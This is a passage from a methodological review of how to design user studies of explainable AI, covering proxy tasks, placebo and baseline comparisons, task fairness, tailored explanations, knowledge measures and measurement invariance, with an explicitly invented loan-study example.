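*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, describes an experiment that fits the first half of the rule. Experienced chess players chose moves using maps that highlighted important positions on the board. One kind of map improved their choices, while two others made them worse by highlighting too many positions or too few. The experiment shows which kind of map is better for choosing a move, but it can't show whether players would look at the map if nobody had put it in front of them, or whether the same map would help a programmer find faults in the chess program.

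Müller also describes research with professional AI developers who used saliency maps to debug image classifiers. In prototype tools that combined several kinds of explanation, they used global explanations for the model's behaviour on the majority of images, which it classified correctly, and saliency maps for its mistakes. Some stopped searching once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples. An experiment that ended when the participant reported a bug would have missed this early stopping. But observing developers in this way doesn't show how many more bugs they found because of the maps, or which part of a tool helped them.

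The rule ties objectives to qualitative methods more tightly than necessary. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts approved or declined past online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. Acting on a model's output is an objective, yet the researchers could compare the analysts' average performance with different explanations and with none. Researchers can score an objective whenever it ends in a decision with a known right answer. Contesting a refusal is harder to score because success also depends on the bank.

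### When people decide for themselves

The most familiar substitute task is guessing the model's output, and the standard warning against it is *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports two online experiments that used the same 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. People who saw explanations had one type for 12 meals and the other type for the other 12.

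In the substitute task, participants knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. Buçinca and colleagues kept 183 of 200 recruits after dropping those who failed simple questions, such as what colour the sky is. In a separate experiment with real decisions, participants judged the fat content themselves, and 102 of 113 recruits remained. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

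| | Similar photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitute task** | | |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| **Real decisions** | | |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
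| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the photographs in the substitute task, but the ingredient lists when they made real decisions. They preferred the lists even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. That 15-point gap did not show up in the substitute task, where participants predicted the AI equally well with both types of explanation.

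Buçinca and colleagues suggest that mental effort caused the reversal. Predicting the AI's decision requires studying the explanation, and participants rated the lists as more demanding, so they favoured the photographs. People who make their own decisions can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, which may be what they did with the lists. This is plausible, but the second experiment didn't measure effort, and only participants in the substitute task knew the true fat content. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

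People got 46% of the meals right on their own, 68% with a recommendation, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. The AI alone would have scored 75%. The 6-point gain from explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the test treated 2,016 answers as independent when they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom had no explanations. The evidence for the gain is therefore weaker than that p-value would normally indicate.

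Average accuracy also hid the difference between the two types of explanation. The AI was wrong about only a quarter of the meals, so the photographs' 15-point lead on those meals contributed less than 4 points to the overall difference, and the lists' lead on the other meals offset about 2 of those points. A study should therefore report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

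Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to make the real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, as in the substitute task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, although most were graduate students and could have differed from the online participants anyway. Researchers who study an objective through observation would be safer asking questions after the participant has finished.

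### The same maps in different tasks

Müller found a similar divide across the 68 studies of saliency maps. In 54% of them, the task was about the AI, such as predicting its output or spotting a bias. In 40%, it was about the image, such as naming a bird or finding a disease, and the rest included both. Maps fairly consistently helped people detect biases, but rarely helped them classify everyday objects, similar species or medical scans. Most of the apparent successes came from comparisons with a weak baseline, such as random guessing.

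The effect of the AI's accuracy also depended on the task. When the question was about the AI, maps mostly helped if the AI was wrong, but when the question was about the image, they helped only if the AI was right. In one medical study, maps improved doctors' diagnoses when the disease was present but led them to see disease in healthy patients. Two teams could test the same map with the same doctors and reach different conclusions because one used more healthy patients.

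A study should report what kind of mistake participants had to find, because even an exact description of their task may not be enough. Müller discusses three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022) in which all participants had to predict the model's output. Saliency maps helped when the model relied on a bias and when it correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help when the model kept confusing two similar classes, because they show which parts of an image influenced the output but not how the model used them. In the typology of Suresh and colleagues, "detect mistaken behaviour" would cover both the bias and the confusion.

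Müller's comparison across tasks is limited because she included studies regardless of their quality, and only 53% reported statistical tests. Few studies gave people more than one task, so the studies with different tasks also differed in their images, models and participants. Buçinca and colleagues offer better evidence on this point because they kept the AI and its explanations nearly constant, but they tested only one domain. Müller and Buçinca's team agree that people's success at predicting or criticising a model is poor evidence that an explanation will improve their own decisions.

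### What each comparison measures

A study can compare people who receive an explanation with four other groups.

| Comparison group | What its members see | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The case only | The recommendation and the explanation together |
| AI without explanation | The case and the recommendation | Having an explanation, whatever it contains |
| Placebo explanation | The same, plus a text or picture with no information about the decision | The information in the explanation |
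| Rival explanation | The same, plus the output of another method | Which of two methods works better |

Explanations are easiest to overrate when the only comparison is with no AI. In the experiment on meals, people with explanations did 28 points better than people without the AI, but the recommendation alone accounted for 22 of those points. Expectations can add to the gap, because people without the AI lack both its advice and the belief that it is helping them. According to the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's report *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, that belief alone improves performance, and even sceptics expected the AI to help.

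User studies usually compare explanations with the AI's output alone. Mohseni and colleagues (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, found this comparison in most of the study designs they reviewed, and only some designs had a group without AI. Müller counts 47 of 68 saliency map studies (69%) that compared showing a map with showing no explanation, although she gives the share as 56% elsewhere. Of the 47, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can find all three under different conditions.

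Placebo groups are much rarer, and most of the 607 papers that Pičulin and colleagues surveyed lack either a baseline or a placebo. Mohseni and colleagues trace the idea to an experiment in which people were more willing to comply with a request that came with a reason, even a meaningless one. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shymanski and colleagues (2025) in which users found placebo explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

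Lukassen and colleagues ran a placebo test on explanations that language models wrote for forecasts of a household's electricity use. The judges were also language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Adding text raised their confidence whether or not it was informative, and real explanations didn't improve accuracy in any of five tasks. The experiment is a useful template for a study with people, but it provides little evidence of how people would respond.

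A placebo explanation must be uninformative but not misleading. For a loan refusal, "We compared your application with our lending criteria" would work, but a list of random weights would not, because it gives false information. In one study that Müller reviewed, the substitute maps highlighted visually striking parts of the image and had nothing to do with the model. People predicted the model's behavior less well with these maps than with none, so the real maps did better than the substitutes partly because the substitutes made people's predictions worse. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, recommend comparing an explanation both with no explanation and with another kind, such as a random one. Including both comparison groups would reveal this problem.

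Comparing an explanation with a rival is a fair test for choosing between the two methods, but both may be useless. Twenty-five of Müller's 68 studies compared standard saliency maps with extended versions or other types of explanation, and the standard maps performed worse in 76% of those studies. About half of the publications were papers about a new technique with a user study added, so some researchers probably chose tasks that suited their own method.

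### Tasks that favour one explanation

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to design a task fair to every method. The most common problem is a question that one explanation answers directly. "How much more would the applicant have had to earn?" favours a counterfactual, and "Which entry lowered the score most?" favours feature weights. Either question tests whether people can read the explanation, but not whether they can use it to find a mistake. In one study that Müller describes, participants chose between classes with labels such as "class 1" and "class 2", so the saliency maps were their only information.

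Researchers can catch this with a small pilot in which they give a few people the explanations without the cases and ask them the study's questions. If people do well with one type of explanation and badly with the other, the questions probably give away the answer for the first type. Researchers should also include cases in which each method points to the mistake and cases in which it doesn't, and report the results separately.

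The opposite problem is a task that leaves no room for any explanation to help. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, describes a check that she developed with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. It compares two scores that an ideal decision-maker could achieve:

Room for improvement = score with full information about each case − score of the best fixed answer

Suppose participants have to judge whether 100 loan refusals were sound, and 90 were. Someone who always answers "sound" scores 90%. If an ideal reader of the files would score 95%, the best explanation could improve on that by only 5 points. With equal numbers of sound and faulty refusals, always answering "sound" scores 50%, which leaves 45 points to gain.

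The check can also account for what the intended users already know. The researchers collect people's judgements without the AI, then estimate how much an ideal decision-maker with those judgements would gain from also seeing the files. If experienced loan officers already catch nearly every faulty refusal, the gain will be small, and researchers could learn little about the explanation from a null result.

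In the first experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, judges had to say which of four bands a forecast's error fell into. Since 29 of the 60 forecasts belonged in the same band, always choosing that band would have scored 48%. The judges scored 42% with feature weights and accuracy figures, and 39% when they also had the written explanation. The explanation may have been useless, but the experiment is a poor test of it because the judges scored below a fixed answer with or without it.

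The check requires a right answer for every case and a reliable estimate of the ideal score. It also doesn't show whether a task is fair to two rival methods. Most explanation methods work from the inputs and the prediction, which the ideal decision-maker already has, so they can't raise the ideal score and can help only real people, who overlook things.

Researchers can make a task fairer by removing the influence of prior knowledge, but the result then applies to fewer situations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify artificial time series with explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants could not rely on field knowledge or visual intuition, so differences between the groups should come from the explanations' correctness. However, this design also excludes most of the knowledge a physician or loan officer would bring to the task, so it is unsuitable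 for studying how explanations work alongside that knowledge.

### Explanations written for each group

Language models can now rewrite an explanation for each kind of reader, which makes it harder to compare groups. Suppose loan officers read a technical text and score 80%, while applicants read a simple one and score 70%. The gap could come from the readers or from the texts. Researchers can separate the two effects only if each group reads both texts.

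| | Text for applicants | Text for officers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 70% | 60% |
| Loan officers | 78% | 80% |

Applicants gain 10 points from the text written for them and officers gain 2, so the average gain from tailoring is 6 points. If researchers had tested each group only on its own text, they would have had just the applicants' 70% and the officers' 80%, and could have concluded that the officers' text was better. Adding a third, general text would show whether tailoring beats ordinary clear writing, since people may do better with their own text only because the other group's text confuses them.

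Readers may not be able to tell whom a tailored explanation is meant for. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) had a language model write explanations of work plans for teams of robots and people. Each explanation was tailored to AI experts, experts in finance or administration, or non-experts. Five computer scientists then sorted 72 explanations by intended reader. They were right 49.8% of the time for a construction project and 62.4% for a farming one, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

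Texts for non-experts were the hardest to recognise, at 36.7% and 23.3%, although non-experts need simple language most. The design may partly explain this. The prompts combined every profile with every tone, so half the texts for non-experts came with an instruction to be technical and formal. The raters also included no non-experts or people from finance, who might have noticed different cues.

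In a second study, Vázquez and colleagues showed 32 people an explanation, asked what level of detail, tone and format they preferred, and generated a new version to match. For the construction project, AI experts' ratings rose 21 times and fell 10 times, non-experts' rose 16 times and fell 13, and the four domain experts' rose 3 times and fell 7. The groups started with different explanations, and everyone saw the adapted version second. No group received a second version unrelated to its preferences, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to adaptation.

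Readers may also recognise that a text is meant for them without finding it more useful. Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, asked three biologists, three game developers and three philosophers to rate answers to general questions such as how DNA works. One version came from a prompt that only named the group. For another, the researchers also adjusted the model's internal activations towards the group's typical style and knowledge. The experts rated the adjusted texts as better tailored (4.17 against 3.12 out of 5) but less helpful (3.64 against 4.03) and less plausible (3.87 against 4.56).

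The game developers, for instance, received an explanation of DNA that was mostly about game code. In an automatic check, tailoring also lowered the share of statements that a reference source supported. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and a larger one balanced tailoring and factual support better. Still, researchers studying tailored explanations should check that all versions contain the same facts. Otherwise, one group may do worse because its text is less accurate. Researchers should also generate the texts before the study, keep them fixed and publish them with the prompts, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

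### A complete design for a loan study

The following design tests whether feature weights or counterfactuals help people contest a refused loan. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder | Applicants whom a bank has refused a personal loan because of a model's score |
| Profile | Data domain: personal knowledge of their income and debts, and practice in keeping household accounts. Milieu: personal experience of being refused. Machine learning: none required |
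| Participants | 336 adults whom a lender has refused in the past two years. The researchers record any training in lending or computing |
| Missing knowledge | Participants judge other people's refusals, so each case includes a one-page life history in place of their own memories |
| Goal and objective | Understanding the model; contesting a decision |
| Task | Detect mistaken behaviour: decide whether a wrong entry in the bank's file is grounds for overturning the refusal, and name the entry |
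| Cases | 12 refusals, each with one wrong entry, such as a repaid debt that the bank still counts. Correcting it would reverse the decision in six cases and change nothing in the other six |
| Conditions | 84 people each, assigned at random: no explanation, placebo, feature weights or counterfactual. Everyone gets the refusal letter, the bank's file and the life history |
| Fairness | Each real explanation mentions the wrong entry in half of the reversible cases and half of the others. A pilot tests the explanations without the files |
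| Main outcome | Share of the 12 cases in which the participant appeals and names the right entry, or correctly doesn't appeal. Never appealing scores 50% |
| Other outcomes | Missed appeals, pointless appeals, wrong entries noticed, time taken, and whether the participant opened the explanation |
| Main comparisons | Weights with placebo, counterfactual with placebo, and weights with counterfactual |
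| Study of the objective | 12 other refused applicants draft an appeal against their own refusal. A researcher watches and interviews them afterwards |

The study has no group without AI because participants are contesting the model's decision. Participants choose whether to open the explanation, as they would at home, and the analysis includes those who don't. With 84 people in each group, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points in any one of the main comparisons. This assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, which the pilot should check, and that the researchers divide the usual 5% significance threshold by three.

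If the real explanations and the placebo raise scores equally, participants probably benefited from being prompted to look at the file again. If the counterfactual beats the placebo only when it mentions the entry that is wrong, it helps by pointing to the error, and an applicant whose counterfactual mentions a different entry would be no better off.

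## Measuring knowledge and outcomes consistently across groups

Suresh and colleagues' grid lists nine kinds of knowledge but has no test or questionnaire for any of them. To report that participants had "instrumental knowledge of machine learning", a team must decide what to ask and which answers qualify, so two teams using the grid could describe the same loan officer differently. Outcome measures can also be inconsistent across groups, because a satisfaction score of 3 from a data scientist may not mean the same as a 3 from a loan applicant.

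### Three studies, three questions about experience

The questions about experience in published user studies are hard to reconcile. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether an image classifier would detect a zebra in each of 40 pictures. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences*, had data scientists and subject experts try tools that build models automatically, and based their main analysis on 38 participants. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether 200 online participants understood four kinds of explanation.

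| Study | What participants rated | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra pictures | Expertise with interpretability methods | 0: didn't know the term | 3: had researched and implemented such methods |
| Model-building tools | Data science expertise | 0: no experience in data analysis | 6: extensive coursework and professional experience |
| Four explanations | Knowledge of machine learning algorithms | "No knowledge" | "Moderate knowledge" was the highest answer anyone gave on a five-point scale |

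No formula converts one of these scales into another. A 3 is the top of the first scale but the middle of the second. The first measures what people have done, while the third measures how much they think they know. The second combines courses with jobs, so someone with ten years of work experience and no courses has no obvious answer. Gleaves and colleagues also describe their scale as having six points, although whole-number scores from 0 to 6 would give seven.

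Even within one study, a rough scale can hide differences between groups. Schrouff and colleagues report no significant difference in interpretability expertise between their three experimental groups, but they used paired t-tests, which are meant for repeated measurements of the same people. The group that saw the most explanations averaged 1.1 (SD 0.5), against 1.8 (SD 0.9) in the group that saw none, and an ordinary t-test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.001. The less experienced group still predicted the classifier's answers best (82% correct, against 69%), so the imbalance probably didn't cause the main result.

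### Self-ratings, years, credentials and tests

Self-ratings take seconds to collect, but they agree poorly with tested knowledge. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan a self-rating questionnaire and a multiple-choice test built on the same framework. Correlations between parts of the questionnaire and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Even at 0.24, self-ratings account for only about 6% of the variation in test scores. Short subscales are noisy, which lowers correlations, but correcting for this would raise the strongest one only to about 0.3.

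Part of the gap may come from the questions. One self-rating statement was about being able to tell AI devices from other devices. One test question asked which classroom task suits a chatbot set to a high "temperature", which makes its answers more varied. A teacher could honestly agree with the statement and still get the question wrong.

Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that had compared total scores on a self-rating questionnaire with total scores on a test. The correlations were 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05, and the combined estimate was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire, so scores on a different questionnaire might correlate more strongly with test scores. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduced one of the tests, cites earlier research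 outside AI in which people's ratings of their own knowledge had little or no relation to their actual knowledge.

The errors in self-ratings may also differ between groups. Of the 186 teachers in Zhang and colleagues' sample who had studied AI literacy before, 75 belonged to a cluster whose members rated themselves slightly above average but scored around or below average on the test. No such cluster appeared among the 102 teachers without that training. If this holds elsewhere, a study that compares trained and untrained people by self-rating will exaggerate the difference in what they know.

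Gleaves and colleagues found a similar separation. Self-rated data science expertise grouped with self-rated number skills, while three tests of numeracy and reasoning formed a separate factor. The tests predicted how well participants felt they could make sense of a tool's output, but the self-ratings predicted none of the four outcomes. The study had only 38 participants, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

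Years of practice are measured in the same unit in every study. The participants in the zebra study had between 0 and 25 years of machine learning experience, and those at the bottom of the range had only taken classes. But years measure exposure rather than skill, and one study may count from the first course and another from the first job. Credentials are easy to verify and are good evidence that someone once met a standard of formal knowledge. They are weaker evidence of current skill, and no evidence of an applicant's experience of being refused.

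Tests of AI knowledge have improved quickly. Verí describes GLAT, a 20-question test of generative AI literacy whose scores predicted performance on tasks with generative AI better than self-rated proficiency with ChatGPT did. AICOS-S has 12 questions and norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults. Its median score is 8, and a score of 11 marks roughly the top 15%. The test is useful for describing loan applicants but probably not for distinguishing a recent machine learning graduate from a researcher with 20 years' experience, since both might answer every question correctly.

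A sensible minimum is to give all participants the same short published test and ask them factual questions about courses taken, years of using similar models and the number of similar cases handled. Self-ratings are worth adding if the study is about confidence. Researchers should collect this information before they show any explanations, because people who have just struggled with a chart may rate themselves lower.

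### Instruments for each part of the grid

The table suggests a way to measure each of the nine kinds of knowledge.

| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | AI-literacy test, courses taken | Practical task, graph-literacy test | Interview about models the person has built or used |
| Data domain | Professional examination or subject test | Accuracy on a few cases without AI | Number of similar cases handled, interview about memorable ones |
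| Milieu | Courses taken, short quiz on the relevant law or history | Questions about what the person has done, such as filing a complaint | Questions about events, interview |

Published instruments are easiest to find for formal knowledge of machine learning. They let readers compare a study's participants with other groups. In a study by Xuan and colleagues, participants averaged 2.46 correct answers on a four-question test of reading graphs, close to the 2.2 that an earlier study found in the US population. Readers can therefore tell that these participants read graphs about as well as the general public, which self-ratings could not have shown.

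Measuring instrumental knowledge requires a practical task, and the best task depends on the job. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) compared general AI-literacy tests with a task modelled on real work. Verí describes the setting as robotics training in the US Navy and says the task was more informative about applied AI literacy than the general tests. But a robotics task is useless for describing loan officers, so researchers who choose the more informative measure lose some comparability across groups. A team that can run both should use the task to analyse its own results and the general test to describe its participants to others.

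The simplest way to measure skill in the data domain is to test how well people judge a few cases before they see the AI. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) offers a way to score how well users understand each input in a table of data. A bank might find that applicants understand "monthly income" but not "credit utilisation", and reword an explanation before testing it. The scale covers only part of data-domain knowledge, because someone can understand every input without knowing which ones matter for repayment.

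Personal knowledge and knowledge of the milieu are harder to measure. Verí's review covers AI knowledge and use, and other fields may well have questionnaires for some of the rest, such as distrust of institutions. But a questionnaire can't list what an applicant remembers about the lenders on her street, so researchers have to interview people. They will learn more from "Tell me about the last time a lender turned you down" than from "What do you know about lending?", which invites people to talk about courses they have taken.

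To make the interviews comparable, two people can code each transcript for the same points, such as whether a relative was refused a loan or whether the participant has ever appealed, and report how often they agreed. Ten-minute interviews with 336 participants would take 56 hours. A faster plan is to interview 20 people and turn the points that come up most often into factual questions for everyone else.

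### What each outcome can test

Rong and colleagues sorted the outcomes in their survey of 97 papers into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of people and AI. The table splits these groups further, because the outcomes within a group can move in different directions. The definition of appropriate reliance follows Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*

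| Outcome | Definition | Needs it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | Share of decisions that match a known right answer | Acting on an output; detecting mistakes; contesting a decision, if the cases have right answers |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepting the AI's correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice | Acting on an output; judging one prediction's reliability |
| Actual understanding | Share of correct answers to questions about the model | Understanding; seeing what information is used; seeing how factors influence the output; knowing strengths and limits |
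| Perceived understanding | How well people think they understand | Whether people feel able to justify an action, but not whether their reasons are right |
| Trust | Confidence in the system and willingness to let it decide | Building trust, provided the study also checks whether the system deserves it |
| Satisfaction | How far people feel that the explanation meets their needs | Whether people want the explanation; none of the five tasks |

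Decision accuracy and appropriate reliance are easy to confuse. Suppose two loan officers each make 20 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in 15 of them. The first officer accepts every recommendation. The second accepts 12 of the 15 correct recommendations and rejects three of the five wrong ones. Both make 15 correct decisions, an accuracy of 75%. But the second officer rejects 60% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the correct ones, while the first rejects none. To measure reliance, researchers should ask each officer for a decision before showing the AI's recommendation, because an officer who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone.

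*The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020) measured accuracy on a single task. Thirty data science practitioners, from students to researchers, judged whether a model's predictions about 12 hospital patients were right. Their accuracy rose from 52.2% with one explanation of each prediction to 65.8% with four, and the share of "definitely" answers rose from 23.1% to 35.3%. Half the predictions were wrong by design, so always answering "right" would have scored 50%. Everyone saw the single explanation first, so some of the gain may have come from looking at each patient for longer.

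Actual and perceived understanding need separate measures. Rong and colleagues found that explanations usually improve perceived understanding but have mixed effects on actual understanding. Xuan and colleagues studied what people wrongly infer from explanations. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that the explanation showed to be true or false and one that it did not, and could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

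On the first kind of statement, participants answered 85% correctly with a chart showing how two measurements affect the prediction, 68% with feature importance, 53% with counterfactuals and 50% with the model's structure. They also rated the chart and feature importance as easier to understand. On the second kind, counterfactuals did best, but only 39% of participants recognised that the explanation didn't contain the answer, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Participants who read too much into feature importance or the model's structure were more confident than those who saw the limits. A study that measured only perceived understanding would therefore have favoured the explanations that people misread most, which matters for an applicant who needs to know what the bank's letter leaves out.

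Truss and colleagues measured only perceptions. When they added text written by a language model to charts that explained AI predictions, 128 participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on five-point scales. The text may have helped people understand the charts, or it may just have sounded reassuring. Only a test of understanding could distinguish the two. Buçinca and colleagues have already shown that people can prefer an AI whose mistakes they catch less often.

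Satisfaction questionnaires often mix several outcomes. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) prints the eight statements of a recent version. One statement is about understanding how the model works, and another is about judging when to trust it. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022) based its 12-question trust scale on this satisfaction scale, with questions about faith, reliance, satisfaction and comprehension. Similar questions can therefore count as satisfaction in one study and as trust in another.

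Groups that find a tool equally transparent can also differ in how much transparency they need. For example, an applicant and a data scientist might give the tool the same rating, while only the data scientist wants to know more. The TechTra scales, which Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach present in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, measure both how transparent people find a technology and how much transparency they need.

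### Equally satisfied, but with different scores

Comparing two groups' questionnaire scores makes sense only if the questionnaire works the same way in both, a property called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) formally defines it as people with the same true attitude having the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) gives an example where this fails, from research on childhood depression that follows children into adulthood. The statement "the child cries easily" is a stronger sign of depression in a 19-year-old man than in a 6-year-old girl.

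The usual model treats each answer as

score = intercept + loading × true attitude + error

The true attitude is what the researcher wants to know but can't observe. The loading is how much the score rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the average score of people whose attitude is zero, and the error is everything else that affects the answer. Researchers test invariance in three steps, which *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) describes.

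1. **Same structure.** The same statements belong together in both groups. If applicants treat trust and distrust as opposites but data scientists treat them as two separate things, a single trust score doesn't describe both groups.
2. **Same loadings.** A one-unit change in attitude moves the score equally in both groups. Researchers can then compare how strongly the attitude relates to other things, such as use of the system.
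3. **Same intercepts.** People with the same attitude give the same score on average. Only then can researchers compare the groups' average scores.

Suppose applicants and data scientists rate an explanation on eight statements, and both groups have a true satisfaction of 1. Every loading is 1. Every intercept is 2, except that data scientists have an intercept of 0 for the two statements about detail and completeness, because they know how much an explanation usually leaves out.

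| | Applicants | Data scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Two statements about detail and completeness | 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Six other statements | 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 |
| Average of all eight | 3.0 | 2.5 |

A paper would report that applicants were more satisfied by half a point on a five-point scale, even though the two groups were equally satisfied. Adding participants would only make the researchers more certain of this false difference.

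To test for this, researchers fit the model to both groups, first with separate loadings and intercepts, then with equal loadings, and finally with equal intercepts as well. If the fit gets much worse at a step, the kind of invariance tested at that step fails. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1, and many researchers treat a drop of more than 0.01 as failure. This cutoff is a convention, and *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), for instance, allows a drop of just under 0.02 for equal loadings.

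### No test found between experts and lay people

A limited search found no study that tests whether a satisfaction or trust scale is invariant between experts and lay people. Existing validation work mostly examines other properties. *Metrics for Explainable AI* tested whether the satisfaction scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones, using eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers. The stated aims of *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), which rates a person's whole experience with an explanation system, include consistency and stability over time but not invariance.

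Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, examined the trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most. An earlier version, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), set out to test whether the questionnaire measures trust and distrust as one attitude or two. The answer matters for the first step of an invariance test, but it doesn't show whether experts and lay people respond alike. Verí reports that McGrath and colleagues validated a 12-item trust scale and a three-item version for AI, and that scores on both changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was. Scores can change this way in every group even if the scale's intercepts differ between groups.

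The nearest evidence is *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), which tested whether a questionnaire about reliance on AI worked the same way for students of science and technical subjects as for other students. Requiring equal loadings across the two groups, and then equal intercepts, lowered the CFI by at most 0.002 each time, so the questionnaire passed this test. This is encouraging, but studying a science or technical subject doesn't make someone an expert in AI, and the model's basic fit was only borderline.

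Scales have worked less consistently across countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured support for military AI in nine countries. When the analysis treated support as a single attitude, requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by only 0.002, but also requiring equal intercepts lowered it by a further 0.015, which exceeds the usual limit. When the analysis separated support into two attitudes, the drop from requiring equal intercepts was 0.009, just within the limit. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found that a trust scale worked alike for men and women, but the analysis had to let the intercepts of some items vary between nationalities. In both studies, people in different countries could have the same attitude and still give different average scores, as the applicants and data scientists do in the invented example.

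*An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) advises researchers to specify their target group, partly because they need to know where an instrument has been validated. Most teams that study experts can't validate an instrument on their own. An invariance test usually needs at least 100 people in each group, and the studies with professionals that Kim and colleagues reviewed averaged 24 participants. If 20 such teams used identical wording and published each participant's answer to each statement, their combined data would cover about 480 professionals.

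### What to do when invariance fails

The simplest solution is to compare explanations within each group. Suppose a better explanation raises true satisfaction from 1 to 2 in both groups of the invented example. The applicants' average rises from 3.0 to 4.0 and the data scientists' from 2.5 to 3.5. Both gain 1.0, because the intercept cancels out:

gain in score = loading × gain in true attitude

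Comparing the size of the gains still requires equal loadings. If the data scientists' loadings were all 0.5, their score would rise by only half a point for the same improvement. Truss and colleagues found that the added text helped most among participants with the least previous exposure to explanation methods. These participants may have gained more, or their ratings may have been more sensitive to an equal improvement. When loadings differ, it is safer to ask only whether the groups preferred the same explanation.

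This approach also assumes that the explanation doesn't change how people use the scale. An applicant who reads a very detailed explanation may realise how little she learned from the first one, and judge "complete" by a stricter standard. Randomly assigning people to explanations doesn't solve this, because only those who see the detailed version change their standard.

Behavioural outcomes avoid the problem of interpreting ratings. Researchers can check whether an applicant finds the incorrect entry in her file without knowing what she means by "satisfied". But behaviour can also mean different things in different groups. A doctor may reject an AI's advice because the hospital would hold her responsible for a mistake, while a student in the same experiment rejects it only if he thinks it is wrong. Comprehension questions can be unfair too. If a question uses the word "feature" to mean an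 input, some applicants will get it wrong even though they understand the explanation.

If researchers need to compare attitudes, they can anchor the comparison on statements that work the same way in both groups and let the intercepts of the others differ. In the example, anchoring on the six statements that aren't about detail or completeness correctly gives both groups an average of 3.0. Anchoring on the other two would make the data scientists appear two points less satisfied. The larger set of statements isn't necessarily the right one, so researchers should choose the anchors in advance, ideally after hearing a few people from each group think aloud as they answer. They can also drop groups that don't fit, as *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* did with countries in one of its analyses, but a study with only two groups would then have nothing left to compare.

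Statements that fail as anchors are still worth reporting. The data scientists may rate completeness low because the explanation really is incomplete, and the applicants may not have noticed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review by Lopes and colleagues, which similarly says that satisfaction ratings are more useful from experts because lay people's ratings may not reflect the quality of an explanation. Reporting the two statements separately lets readers see what the data scientists thought was missing.

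## Comparing results across studies

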